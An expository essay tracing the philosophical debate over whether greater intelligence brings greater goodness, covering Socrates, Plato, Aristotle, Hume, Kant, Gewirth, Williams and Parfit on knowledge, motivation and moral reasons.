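# Philosophical roots of the idea that greater intelligence brings greater goodness

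## What the idea claims, and Socrates' version: virtue is knowledge

Many philosophers have held that intelligence and goodness grow together, so that anyone who understood the world well enough would also act well. The best-known early version comes from Socrates, who taught in Athens in the fifth century BC, wrote nothing, and is known mainly through the dialogues of his follower Plato. Socrates held that virtue is knowledge and that people do wrong only out of ignorance. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that morality is a requirement of reason, which any fully rational agent would accept. More recently, Derek Parfit predicted that people thinking under ideal conditions would reach similar beliefs about what they ought to do.

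The opposition is nearly as old. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, thought Socrates had contradicted plain facts about human behaviour. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason alone does not move anyone to act. More recently, the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.

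The idea combines three claims: intelligence leads people to true moral beliefs, those beliefs motivate them to do what is right, and that motivation outweighs their other desires when they act. A landlord might be able to profit by evicting a sick tenant. He may be shrewd about property but not see that the eviction would be wrong. He may see that it would be wrong and not care. Or he may care a little but evict her anyway because he wants the money more. Each case is a counterexample to a different claim, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

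"Intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to whatever ends an agent has, or substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons, including reasons to have some ends and not others. If being intelligent just means responding correctly to reasons, and morality supplies reasons, then intelligence leads to true moral belief almost by definition, but nothing follows about the moral beliefs of a being that is only good at planning.

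Two other doctrines partly determine how far the links can hold. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. If it is right, there are moral truths for intelligence to discover, though intelligence alone might not be enough. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it. An internalist will say that the landlord who sees the wrong and feels nothing has not sincerely judged it wrong. But the motive can be weak, so even an internalist can allow that he sees the wrong, minds a little, and still evicts her. Socrates denied that anyone ever acts against their own judgement of what is best, which is called akrasia in Greek and usually "weakness of will" by English-speaking philosophers.

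### The argument of the *Protagoras*

Socrates makes his fullest case near the end of Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W.R.M. Lamb's translation). Protagoras was a sophist, a teacher who took fees for showing young men how to run their households and become prominent in the city. By this point, according to *Pleasure, Pain, and the Unity of the Soul in Plato's Protagoras* (Mann and de Harven, 2018), he has conceded that wisdom, moderation, justice and piety are fairly close to one another, but he insists that courage is altogether different. Socrates wants to bring courage under wisdom as well, so he asks how strong knowledge is. Most people, he says, think passion, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. Protagoras agrees that this is a mistake, so the two of them have to answer "the many", whose side of the argument Socrates supplies.

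The many argue from experience that people often know which course is best and are free to take it, but take another because pleasure overcomes them. The standard examples are food, drink and sex.

Socrates asks why anyone calls those indulgences bad. The many admit that the indulgences are bad because they later lead to disease and poverty, which bring pain and shut out other pleasures, and not because of the enjoyment itself. They also agree that military service, physical training and having a surgeon cauterize a wound are painful at the time but good because they lead to health, safety and wealth, which in turn bring pleasure or relief from pain. They cannot name any other end that makes a thing good. By their own account, then, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".

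Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good", so "he does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "he does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcomes him". He imagines a rude questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good was worth the bad. It cannot have been, or the man would not have made a mistake. "Being overcome" therefore means accepting a larger amount of bad in exchange for a smaller amount of good.

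The many could object that pleasure now differs from pain later. Socrates replies that the only difference is in quantity, so a person should weigh near and distant pleasures on the same scale and take whichever is heavier. He grants that near things look bigger, as they do to the eye, and concludes that people who choose badly have measured badly. An "art of measurement" would show them the true sizes and keep appearances from misleading them. Plato has Socrates call the experience that the many blame on pleasure "ignorance in the highest degree".

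The dialogue contains no figures, so the ones here are invented. Wine at Friday's party will give a guest 10 units of pleasure, and Saturday's hangover will cause her 15 units of pain. The true balance is −5, so she should leave the wine alone. In this example, distance in time affects her judgment roughly as distance in space affects sight. The apparent size of a pleasure or pain is its true size divided by its distance, counting today as 1, tomorrow as 2, and so on.

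| Seen from | The wine looks like | The hangover looks like | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | to abstain |
| Thursday | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5 | neither |
| Friday | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 | to drink |

On Monday she means to abstain, on Friday she drinks, and on Saturday she is sorry. She never acts against what she believes at the time. (If each day of waiting made pleasures and pains look smaller by the same fraction, she would not change her mind, because the ratio between wine and hangover would be the same on Monday as on Friday.) Storey (2018), in *Sex, Wealth, & Courage*, finds this pattern in the text. A true belief gives way to a temporary false one under what Socrates calls the power of appearance, and then the true belief returns, with regret. On Storey's reading, near pleasures still look large to someone who has the art of measurement,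 but she no longer trusts the appearance, much as someone who understands perspective still sees the far tower as small but knows that it isn't.

If all this works, anyone who knows the good will do it. Moral beliefs would always bring matching motives, people would always act on those motives, and every moral failure would be a failure to know what is good.

### What the argument needs

By swapping the names, the laughing questioner shows only that the weak-willed person makes a bad bargain. People who believe in weakness of will already thought so, and the swap doesn't show that such a bargain is impossible.

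Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, argues that akrasia is impossible only for someone to whom every good appears as more or less the same stuff, a condition missing from the argument so far. Suppose a nurse offers a blood donor two needles that work equally well, one of them much more painful. Choosing the painful needle would be unintelligible, because there is no reason to choose it. A shopper, however, may know that a pair of shoes is worth less than other things the money would buy and still find the shoes irresistible, because shoes attract in a way of their own. This can happen even if the shopper can price everything in one currency. For someone who sees all goods as the same stuff, every choice is like the choice between the needles. Pasnau concludes that the argument rules out akrasia for people with this rare insight, but that the rest of us are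 still as weak-willed as we seemed.

This reading is a little more charitable than the text invites. Socrates declares that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil", and he makes no exception for the unenlightened. Pasnau replies that the whole argument depends on an earlier condition, that the listener can name no good except pleasure. Whatever Plato intended, the argument seems to support at most the restricted conclusion. Pasnau also finds a much shorter argument earlier in the passage, which Protagoras accepts at once. It is that knowledge is so fine a thing that anyone who acts against it never really had it. No counterexample can refute this argument, but it implies that very few people know anything.

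Scholars have disagreed for generations about whether Socrates himself thinks pleasure is the good. Beresford, in the undated draft *The Bogus Hedonism of Plato's Protagoras*, points out that Socrates scolds the Athenians in the *Apology* for caring about money and status instead of their souls, and in the *Crito* turns down a comfortable escape from execution because escaping would be wrong. He doesn't sound like a hedonist in either dialogue. Storey thinks Socrates does defend hedonism, with the refinement that virtuous actions are pleasant too, although they don't look it. Mann and de Harven argue that he never commits himself, because in this kind of cross-examination the premises belong to the person who answers. The dispute matters less given Pasnau's point that any single uniform value could replace pleasure in the argument. But the argument still needs some such value, and most people's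 experience of choosing between a friend, a career and a good dinner does not suggest one.

The hedonism also affects what sort of intelligence Socrates is praising. If pleasure is everyone's end, the measuring art consists of forecasting consequences and adding them up without favouring the near ones, which is close to instrumental intelligence. Without the hedonism, the wise person must also know what is worth having, and that calls for substantive rationality. Elsewhere Plato's Socrates plainly wants this more demanding kind of knowledge. In the *Charmides*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* (2003) recounts, he objects that a "knowledge of knowledge" would not make a life happy without knowledge of good and bad. In Book VI of the *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), he adds that knowing everything else perfectly would be of no use to us if we did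 not know the good. A brilliant general or geometer who behaves badly is therefore no counterexample to "virtue is knowledge", which was never a claim about cleverness in general.

### Whose good does everyone desire?

The *Protagoras* leaves one premise underdeveloped, that people always pursue what they take to be good. Plato's *Meno* (1924, again in Lamb's translation) argues for it. Meno, an ambitious young man, defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that the desire adds nothing to the definition, since everyone has it.

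Meno objects that some people desire bad things. Socrates divides these people into those who mistake the bad thing for a good one, and so really desire the good, and those who supposedly want it while knowing it is bad. He argues that anyone who knows a thing is bad also knows that it harms whoever gets it, and that people who are harmed are miserable to that extent. Since nobody wants to be miserable, nobody desires what they know to be bad. No one's desires are therefore better than anyone else's, so if people differ in virtue, they must differ in something else.

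The meaning of "everyone desires the good" is in dispute, as Wolfsdorf notes in *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (2006). On a "subjectivist" interpretation, people desire whatever seems good to them. It might also mean that they desire what really is good, whether or not they can recognise it. A passage in *Republic* VI suggests this second reading. Socrates says there that many people would settle for the mere appearance of justice, but nobody is content with the mere appearance of the good. The difference matters less for the link between belief and motive than it seems to, because on either reading everyone already has the motivation and only their beliefs need correcting.

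The problem is the word "harms", which in this argument means harm to the person who gets the bad thing. Likewise, the good that everyone desires is their own good. Plato, like most ancient philosophers, took the agent's happiness to be the highest aim of conduct. Suppose a burglar gains 40 from a night's work, the risk of capture takes away 5, and the family he robs loses 60. By Socrates' measuring art, the burglary comes out at +35, because the family's loss is not counted. Measuring more accurately would make him a more effective burglar, but it would not give him a reason to stop. Callicles, an opponent of Socrates in Plato's *Gorgias*, reasons this way when he argues that the most pleasant life belongs to the strong man who exploits the weak.

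The *Meno* goes on to show that Socrates would not accept the burglar's result. Meno agrees that virtue must then be the ability to acquire goods, by which he means health, wealth, gold, silver and high office. When Socrates asks whether acquiring them unjustly still counts as virtue, Meno says that it is vice. Skill at getting things is therefore not enough for virtue without justice, which Socrates has had to bring in from outside the argument.

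To connect the two, Socrates needs the further claim that injustice harms the unjust person, which he does hold. In the *Gorgias* he argues at length that the just life is better for the soul than the unjust one, and supports this with a myth of judgement after death. In the *Crito* he says that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul. The *Protagoras* makes the connection much faster, in the exchange on courage. Socrates argues that going to war is honourable, that whatever is honourable is good, and that whatever is good is pleasant. The coward therefore refuses the pleasanter course, which he can only do through ignorance of what is truly dreadful. Protagoras nods with growing and understandable reluctance, then falls silent. Callicles would have rejected the step from honourable to good.

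Beresford thinks the damage to the soul is not a kind of pain that can be weighed with the rest. If Socrates would feel bad about escaping from prison, it would be because he thought escaping was wrong. The pain depends on that judgement and cannot be the ground for it. So the premise that makes Socrates' measurer a just person, that justice matters in itself, is in tension with the premise that makes weakness of will impossible, that only pleasure counts.

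### Plato's divided soul and the clever rogue

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates take back part of his earlier psychology. Socrates now says that thirst is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink, and he warns his listeners against anyone who argues that because all people desire the good, thirst must be for good drink. He then states the principle that the same thing cannot, in the same part of itself and at the same time, act in opposite ways towards the same object. Yet thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink, and something else, which comes from calculation, holds them back. He concludes that the soul must have at least two parts, reason and appetite.

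Plato introduces a third part of the soul with the story of Leontius, who noticed corpses at the place of execution while walking up from the harbour. He wanted to look but was also disgusted, and for a while he covered his head. Then he ran up to the bodies, called his eyes wretches and told them to take their fill. His anger supports reason against his own desire, so Plato treats it as a part of the soul distinct from appetite, and later as distinct from reason too.

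Leontius is harder for the *Protagoras* to explain than the party guest is. She holds one view on Monday and another on Friday. He has both attitudes at the same moment and loses to one of them. A defender of the earlier account can say that such a person really flickers between two beliefs too fast to notice, a reply that Storey finds plausible. It is a possible description of Leontius, but Plato does not give it. He also prescribes a different remedy. Reason and spirit need a long training in music and gymnastics before they can keep appetite in its place, and no lesson in measurement would do that work. (Shorey, in his notes, warns against reading this as a complete reversal, and *Republic* VI does still say that every soul pursues the good.)

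The arguments so far weaken the links from belief to motive and from motive to conduct. A passage in Book VII concerns the link from intelligence to true belief. Socrates says there that the soul already has the power to learn, and that education turns the soul to face the right way rather than putting sight into blind eyes. Other virtues come by habit and practice, but the power of thought never loses its strength, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on where it is directed. He asks whether his companion has ever noticed how keenly people with a reputation for being bad but smart see whatever interests them. Their sight is good but serves bad ends, so the keener it is, the more harm they do.

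The rogue reasons well, and his reasoning makes him worse, but Plato still sees a connection between intelligence and goodness. Had someone cut the rogue loose in childhood from the leaden weights of gluttony and similar pleasures, the same faculty would have seen the higher things just as sharply. A person who saw the good would have the knowledge that acting wisely requires. But Plato denies that sharper sight itself turns anyone toward the good.

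### Aristotle on knowing and on being clever

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He argues that people who lose control of themselves do not think beforehand that they ought to act as they later do. If ignorance is the cause, Socrates' defenders have to explain what kind of ignorance it is.

Aristotle answers by distinguishing two senses of "know". A person can have knowledge without using it, like a geometer asleep. Action also needs both a general belief ("dry foods are good for all humans") and a belief about the particular case ("this food is dry"), and someone may be using the first but not the second. Strong desire can produce this condition, which Aristotle compares to sleep, madness and drunkenness. He adds that what people say in that state is no proof of knowledge, since drunks can recite the verses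 of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand. Someone who says "I know I shouldn't" while eating cake may be speaking the words as an actor would.

His main example is something sweet, like the cake. A person holds a general belief that they should not taste it, and another that everything sweet is pleasant. They see that this thing is sweet, happen to have an appetite for sweets, and give in to it by tasting.

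Aristotle grants that he has ended up near Socrates, because he holds that passion drags about only the awareness of the particular case, never systematic knowledge itself. But he changes the causal order. For Socrates, a mistake about sizes produces the bad choice, and a lesson in measuring would prevent it. For Aristotle, appetite produces the lapse in knowledge, and students of natural science can explain how the knowledge comes back, just as they can for a man sleeping off his wine. In the puzzles he collects before giving this account, he quotes a proverb: "When water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" Persuasion might change someone who does wrong out of conviction, but the proverb fits the weak-willed person because he is already persuaded that he should act differently.

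His other correction concerns intelligence. Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, which is very nearly instrumental intelligence. Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is mere ruthlessness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*, or "prudence" in some translations) requires cleverness, but it also requires aiming at the right things, which comes from virtue of character. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle holds that only a good person can see this premise clearly, because wickedness distorts our view of it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

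Aristotle still gives intelligence a role in virtue. He observes that children and animals have natural leanings towards courage or fairness, but that without understanding these do harm, just as a powerful body without sight falls more heavily. Understanding turns such a leaning into virtue proper. Socrates was therefore right, Aristotle says, that there is no virtue without practical wisdom, but wrong that the virtues are simply forms of it. Practical wisdom also requires virtue, so a clever but bad person cannot reason their way to goodness, because their reasoning would have to start from a view of what is best, and their character has spoiled that view.

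## Hume and Kant on whether reason alone can make us good

Aristotle thought reason could help determine our ends, at least in people of good character, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought it could not. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he attacked the common view that reason and passion conflict, and that we are virtuous to the extent that we follow reason. He used "passion" to mean any desire or emotion, including gentle ones.

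### Reason and the passions

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He holds that reason can only compare ideas, as in mathematics, or trace causes and effects from experience.

Mathematics alone does not move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, and without some such purpose the total would not affect what he does. Causal reasoning does not motivate us by itself either. When we expect pleasure or pain from a thing, we want it or want to avoid it, and that feeling extends to whatever would cause the thing. Reasoning finds these causal connections, so better reasoning changes what we do. But if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, it cannot matter to us that one produces the other.

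If reason alone cannot move us to act, Hume argues, it cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When people think reason is restraining a passion, he says, another passion is restraining it. Benevolence, kindness to children and the love of life can be so calm that people mistake them for reason. Hume could say that Plato's thirsty man refuses to drink because of a calm love of life.

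Hume adds that a passion is an "original existence", which represents nothing. His anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. Because a passion represents nothing, it cannot be false, so it cannot conflict with reason. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when someone acting on it chooses means that will not work. Hume says that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason, and neither does someone who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger a slight uneasiness. Reason does not even forbid a person to prefer what he admits is his lesser good, which Socrates thought nobody could do.

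Suppose the man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger knows exactly what that destruction would involve. The example also has to assume that he and his finger would survive it. He then has no false belief, and his means are effective. Hume can still call him a monster, but cannot accuse him of a mistake in reasoning.

Philosophers now call Hume's central idea, that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire, the Humean theory of motivation. The theory doesn't depend on his oddest claim, that anger is no more about something than a person's height is. A Humean can accept that anger does seem to be about something, such as an insult, and still hold the theory. Hume's premise that reason has only two kinds of work is easier to challenge. If some things are worth wanting and reason can find out which, his list is incomplete. He describes instrumental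 intelligence very well but assumes it is the only kind.

### Why morality is not a conclusion of reason

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume turns this account against moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that a fully rational agent would accept them. He argues that because morality influences what people feel and do, and reason alone does not, the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason".

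Hume's evidence that morality moves people is that duty often governs them, and that nobody would take such pains to teach moral rules if the rules had no effect. This evidence is not enough for his argument. The belief that a fruit is delicious also affects conduct, through appetite, and reason can discover whether it is true. Moral beliefs might work in the same way and move only people who already want to do right. To rule this out, Hume needs something close to motivational internalism, the view that a moral judgement brings a motive with it. Anyone who rejects internalism can hold that moral truths exist and that reason can discover them, but must then admit that a being could know them all and not care.

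Hume also argues that immorality is not a kind of error. In his example, a man sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and chooses a bad way of reaching it. We pity him for these mistakes but don't think him wicked. A rationalist may answer that wickedness is a mistake about right and wrong themselves. But such a mistake is possible only if right and wrong already exist, so it cannot be what creates them.

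Hume's stranger example is a seedling that grows taller than its parent oak and kills it. He says the relation between the trees is the same as in parricide, yet nobody blames the sapling, so vice cannot consist in relations that reason discovers. He anticipates the objection that saplings have no will, and answers that a will only causes the killing and does not change the relations. This answer is not very convincing, because killing someone while knowing that they gave you life is surely a different relation from shading a tree.

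The rationalists Hume criticized believed that right and wrong are the same for every rational being, God included. Hume replies that they have two things to prove, since "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". Even if every mind could perceive eternal moral relations, the rationalist would have to show that perceiving them must move every well-disposed mind, however different those minds are. That would be a causal connection, which we can learn of only through experience, and nobody has experience of every possible rational mind.

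### The is-ought passage

Hume closes the same part of the *Treatise* by adding that moral writers start by saying what is and is not the case, and then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers need to explain how it follows from what came before. Scholars dispute how much Hume meant by this, but the lesson usually drawn, known as the is-ought gap, is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is.

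"Eviction will make the tenant's illness worse" does not entail "the landlord ought not to evict her". The inference becomes valid if we add the premise that nobody ought to worsen a sick person's illness for profit, but that premise already contains an "ought".

This point concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, not what moves people to act, though people often confuse it with the Humean theory of motivation. The landlord could accept the completed argument and feel nothing, or he could spare the tenant out of pity without drawing any moral conclusion. A philosopher can consistently hold one doctrine and reject the other, as Immanuel Kant did. He denied that observations of human nature could ever yield a moral "ought", but insisted that reason can move us by itself.

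The is-ought gap rules out one way that intelligence could lead to moral belief. A being that knew every physical and psychological fact could not derive a moral conclusion from those facts by logic alone. The gap leaves open whether such a being could know some basic "ought" in another way, perhaps by reflecting on what counts as a reason.

### What knowledge can still do

Hume still expects knowledge to improve conduct in some people. We can use reason to learn that something we would care about exists, and to work out how to get what we want. Once we see that a belief was false, he says, the passion based on it ends without resistance.

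Learning the same fact can make one person act better and another act worse. If two parents each unknowingly give a feverish child a harmful remedy, the one who loves her child will stop at once when she learns the truth, while the one who wants an inheritance will double the dose.

Knowledge also improves moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains that Hume counts a feeling of approval as moral only when it comes from a "general point of view", from which a person can admire an enemy's courage even though it threatens her. To take up that point of view, she has to use reason to work out what effects a trait usually has, and sympathy then makes her feel for the people it affects. So greater intelligence should make a person of ordinary sympathy somewhat better, and perhaps much better where ignorance caused most of the harm. In someone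 without sympathy or some other suitable desire, it would only make selfish plans more effective.

### Kant's universal law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant never directly addresses Hume's arguments about motivation, but his position contradicts them. Johnson and Cureton (2025) write in *Kant's Moral Philosophy* that, for Kant, the supreme principle of morality is a principle of rationality, which all rational agents must follow whatever they desire.

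In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. He uses the word "maxim" for the principle a person actually acts on. Because human beings don't reliably do what reason requires, its requirements take the form of commands, which Kant calls imperatives.

A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they have a certain end. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are both hypothetical imperatives, and Kant says that as instructions they are of equal worth. People can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end, but they could not escape a categorical one. A categorical imperative could not tell people to pursue some desired object, since it would then apply only to those who desired it. Without such an object,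 all that remains is the form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone. The categorical imperative therefore says to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date. His maxim is to make that promise whenever he is short of money, even though he knows he won't keep it. If everyone in need did the same as a matter of natural law, lenders would laugh at such promises, and there would be no promises and no loans. The man cannot will both his plan and a world in which everyone follows it, because the plan works only while people believe promises. Kant thinks wrongdoers half recognise this. They want the moral rule to hold in general but make an exception for themselves, perhaps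 "only for this once".

By Hume's standards, the borrower has made no error, because he believes nothing false and his lie gets him the money. The contradiction arises only in an imagined world where everyone acts on his maxim. Kant still has to show why a rational agent must care whether a maxim could hold in that world.

### From freedom to the moral law

He attempts this in the last part of the *Groundwork*, where the argument runs roughly as follows.

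1. A will is a power to bring things about. A free will is one that nothing alien to it determines, and for Kant this includes the agent's given desires.
2. Causes work according to laws, so a free will cannot be lawless. It must have a law of its own.
3. This law cannot come from an object the agent happens to desire, because the desire would then determine the will.
4. A law drawn from no desired object can require only that the agent's maxim could hold as a law for everyone.
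5. That requirement is the moral law, so a free will stands under the moral law.
6. A being that reasons about what to do has to regard itself as free. It could not treat its judgements as the work of some outside impulse and still regard them as its own.
7. For practical purposes, then, the moral law holds for every rational being that has a will.

Critics have questioned nearly every step of Kant's argument. In an editorial note to his version of Kant's text, Jonathan Bennett points out that Kant first describes all causality as one thing being caused by another, then treats this as true only of unfree causality. If a free cause differs so much from natural causes, it is fair to wonder whether it must still have a law, as they do.

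The requirement that everyone could adopt the maxim is harder to defend. A woman might step back from all her desires, reflect, and adopt the rule of always doing what benefits her most. She would still be following a law, but Kant would say that her will is unfree because the rule has an object, her own happiness. She could answer that she chose the rule freely.

The universal-law test may also be limited in what it can establish. The borrower could restrict his maxim to people with his exact name and birthday, and the practice of promising would survive their lies. (A Kantian will reply that the borrower is not really acting on that principle.) Allen Wood, in the notes to his translation of Kant, says that the test can disqualify particular maxims but, with one exception, cannot establish a positive duty such as keeping promises. By Wood's count, Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* derives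 only the duty of beneficence from the test and bases the other fifteen ethical duties on the formula that requires us to treat humanity as an end in itself.

### The circle and the "fact of reason"

Kant himself raises a more basic worry, that his argument may be circular. We seem to assume that we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then to conclude that the laws bind us because we are free. He tries to escape the circle by arguing that people can regard themselves from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses, a person acts from desires according to natural laws. As a thinking being, the same person belongs to an "intelligible" world and gives the law to their own will. Kant says this removes the suspicion of a circle, but few readers who reject his metaphysics will agree.

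Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant still held that freedom and the moral law imply each other, but now argued that our knowledge must begin with the law, because we have no direct awareness of freedom and experience shows us only natural causes. He imagined a man who claims that his lust is irresistible. The man would plainly control himself if a gallows stood outside the house, ready to hang him immediately afterwards. If his prince threatened him with the same gallows unless he gave false evidence against an honourable man, he might not dare to say that he would refuse, but he would have to admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and in this way he learns that he is free.

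Kant calls this awareness of the law a "fact of reason", since we cannot derive it from anything we knew before. The change protects him from the charge of circularity, but it leaves him without a proof of the moral law. Someone who accepts the law learns from it that they are free, but Kant has no argument for the law to offer someone who sincerely reports no such awareness. Hume could accept everything the man says about the gallows and still attribute his conviction to a calm passion that the man has mistaken for reason.

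Kant does give feeling a place in moral action. He calls respect for the law a feeling that reason produces by itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two interpretations of how it works. In the first, reason moves the will directly and respect is the effect. In the second, our grasp of the law produces respect, and respect moves the will. If the second is right, Hume and Kant agree that nobody acts without feeling, and they disagree only about whether pure reason can create a feeling that moves us. Kant could not settle this with examples, because he concedes in the *Groundwork* that fear of disgrace or some other hidden motive might lie behind any apparently dutiful act. He also concedes that no human being can explain how a mere thought could produce pleasure or displeasure.

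### Clever villains and intelligent devils

Kant did not, however, think that cleverness makes people good. In the first paragraph of the *Groundwork*'s main text, he writes that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely evil if the will that uses them is not good. He adds that coolness makes a villain both more dangerous and more abominable. Later in the book he complains that basing morality on one's own happiness puts the motives for virtue and vice in the same class and merely teaches us to calculate better. This complaint closely fits the measuring art of the *Protagoras*.

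Kant thinks that great intelligence is of little help even in knowing one's duty. He says that the most ordinary mind can see what morality requires, whereas working out what will bring lasting advantage takes knowledge of the world and usually fails. Nor does knowing the moral law ensure obedience to it. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant describes an evil person as one who is conscious of the moral law but has adopted a principle of occasionally deviating from it.

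In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that even a race of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they were intelligent. They would need laws for their own preservation, and a good constitution would set their selfish forces against one another so that each checked the rest. The devils would be good citizens without being morally good. Their intelligence would lead them to behave decently in public, but only while the institutions made it in their interest to do so.

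In the *Religion*, Kant also distinguishes a human predisposition in which reason serves other incentives, as when we compare our happiness with our neighbours', from one in which reason lays down laws unconditionally and respect for the moral law is enough to motivate us. In a footnote he adds that the most rational being in the world might still need objects of desire to move it. It could reason perfectly about how to satisfy its desires without ever suspecting that there was a moral law.

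This is difficult to reconcile with the *Groundwork* if "rational" means the same thing in both books. The most natural way to reconcile them is to suppose that the being in the footnote can have any degree of instrumental intelligence, but its reason cannot move it to act independently of its desires, so it lacks the freedom from which the *Groundwork* derives the moral law. On this reading, Kant's moral rationalism applies only to beings whose reason has that capacity, and a being does not acquire it by becoming better at planning.

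### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to derive a moral law from the fact that people act for purposes, which is harder to deny than Kantian freedom. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards it as worth pursuing. Since pursuing any purpose takes freedom and some basic well-being, every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Gewirth argued that she must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise she would be accepting that others may take them away. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Since this is equally true of every other agent, she contradicts herself unless she grants them the same right. He called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to act in accord with the generic rights of others, meaning their rights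 to freedom and well-being, as well as her own. The main objection is to the step from needing something to having a right to it. A thief needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, but he can do so without claiming that anyone has a duty to leave him alone. Consistency requires him to admit that his victims have as good a reason to defend their freedom as he has to defend his, but this doesn't give him a reason to respect their freedom.

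## Parfit's claims that moral thinkers would converge

Whether Gewirth's thief has any reason to respect his victims' freedom depends on what it takes to have a reason. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from motives he already has. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), who taught at Oxford, thought this was badly wrong. He held that some things give everyone reasons, whatever they want.

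### What it takes to have a reason

Williams's argument runs roughly as follows. A fact can be a reason for someone only if thinking clearly about it could move him to act. Thinking can move him only by building on something he already cares about, which for Williams includes loyalties and long-term projects as well as cravings. So a fact that connects with nothing he cares about gives him no reason. Williams called the reasons that pass this test internal, and denied that there are any external ones. (Motivational internalism, despite the similar name, is a view about moral judgements and not about reasons.)

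Deliberation can still teach people a good deal. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle but has no reason to, because he wants gin. Better information can correct him, but it cannot give a reason to someone with no relevant motive. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal and external reasons* explains that, for Williams, the requirements of justice give a person a reason only if he wants to be just. Even prudence works this way, since a person has a reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if he has a suitably prudent temperament.

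The weakest part of Williams's argument is the claim that thinking must build on an existing motive. If there are external reasons, a clear-headed person might be moved simply by recognising one. Williams can rule this out only by relying on something close to Hume's view that a belief cannot motivate without a desire.

Parfit also objected to the first step. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) distinguished normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are whatever the person acted on. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. If they haven't noticed that the canal is frozen, they have a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate them because they don't know about it. Parfit concluded that reasons and motivation can each exist without the other, and that all reasons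 are external.

Williams could accept nearly everything in the canal story. The jumper presumably wants to avoid breaking his legs, so the ice gives him an internal reason to stay on the bank. To decide between the two views, Parfit needed an example of someone who knows all the facts and still doesn't care.

### The Tuesday man and future agony

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows he will regret it, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. By Hume's standards he has made no error, but Parfit says it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

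Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points out that this example may show less than Parfit wanted. Subjectivists, who think reasons come from desires, can agree that a person's desires should fit together without arbitrary exceptions. The man could meet that standard by becoming indifferent to pain on every future day, which does not seem any better.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit therefore uses an example that does not depend on the calendar. He imagines someone who, even after informed deliberation, has no desire to avoid future agony. Parfit thinks it obvious that this person still has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivism implies that he has none, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false. On Chappell's reading, "agony" here means a state that is wholly bad to experience, which excludes the masochist who gets some pleasure from his pain.

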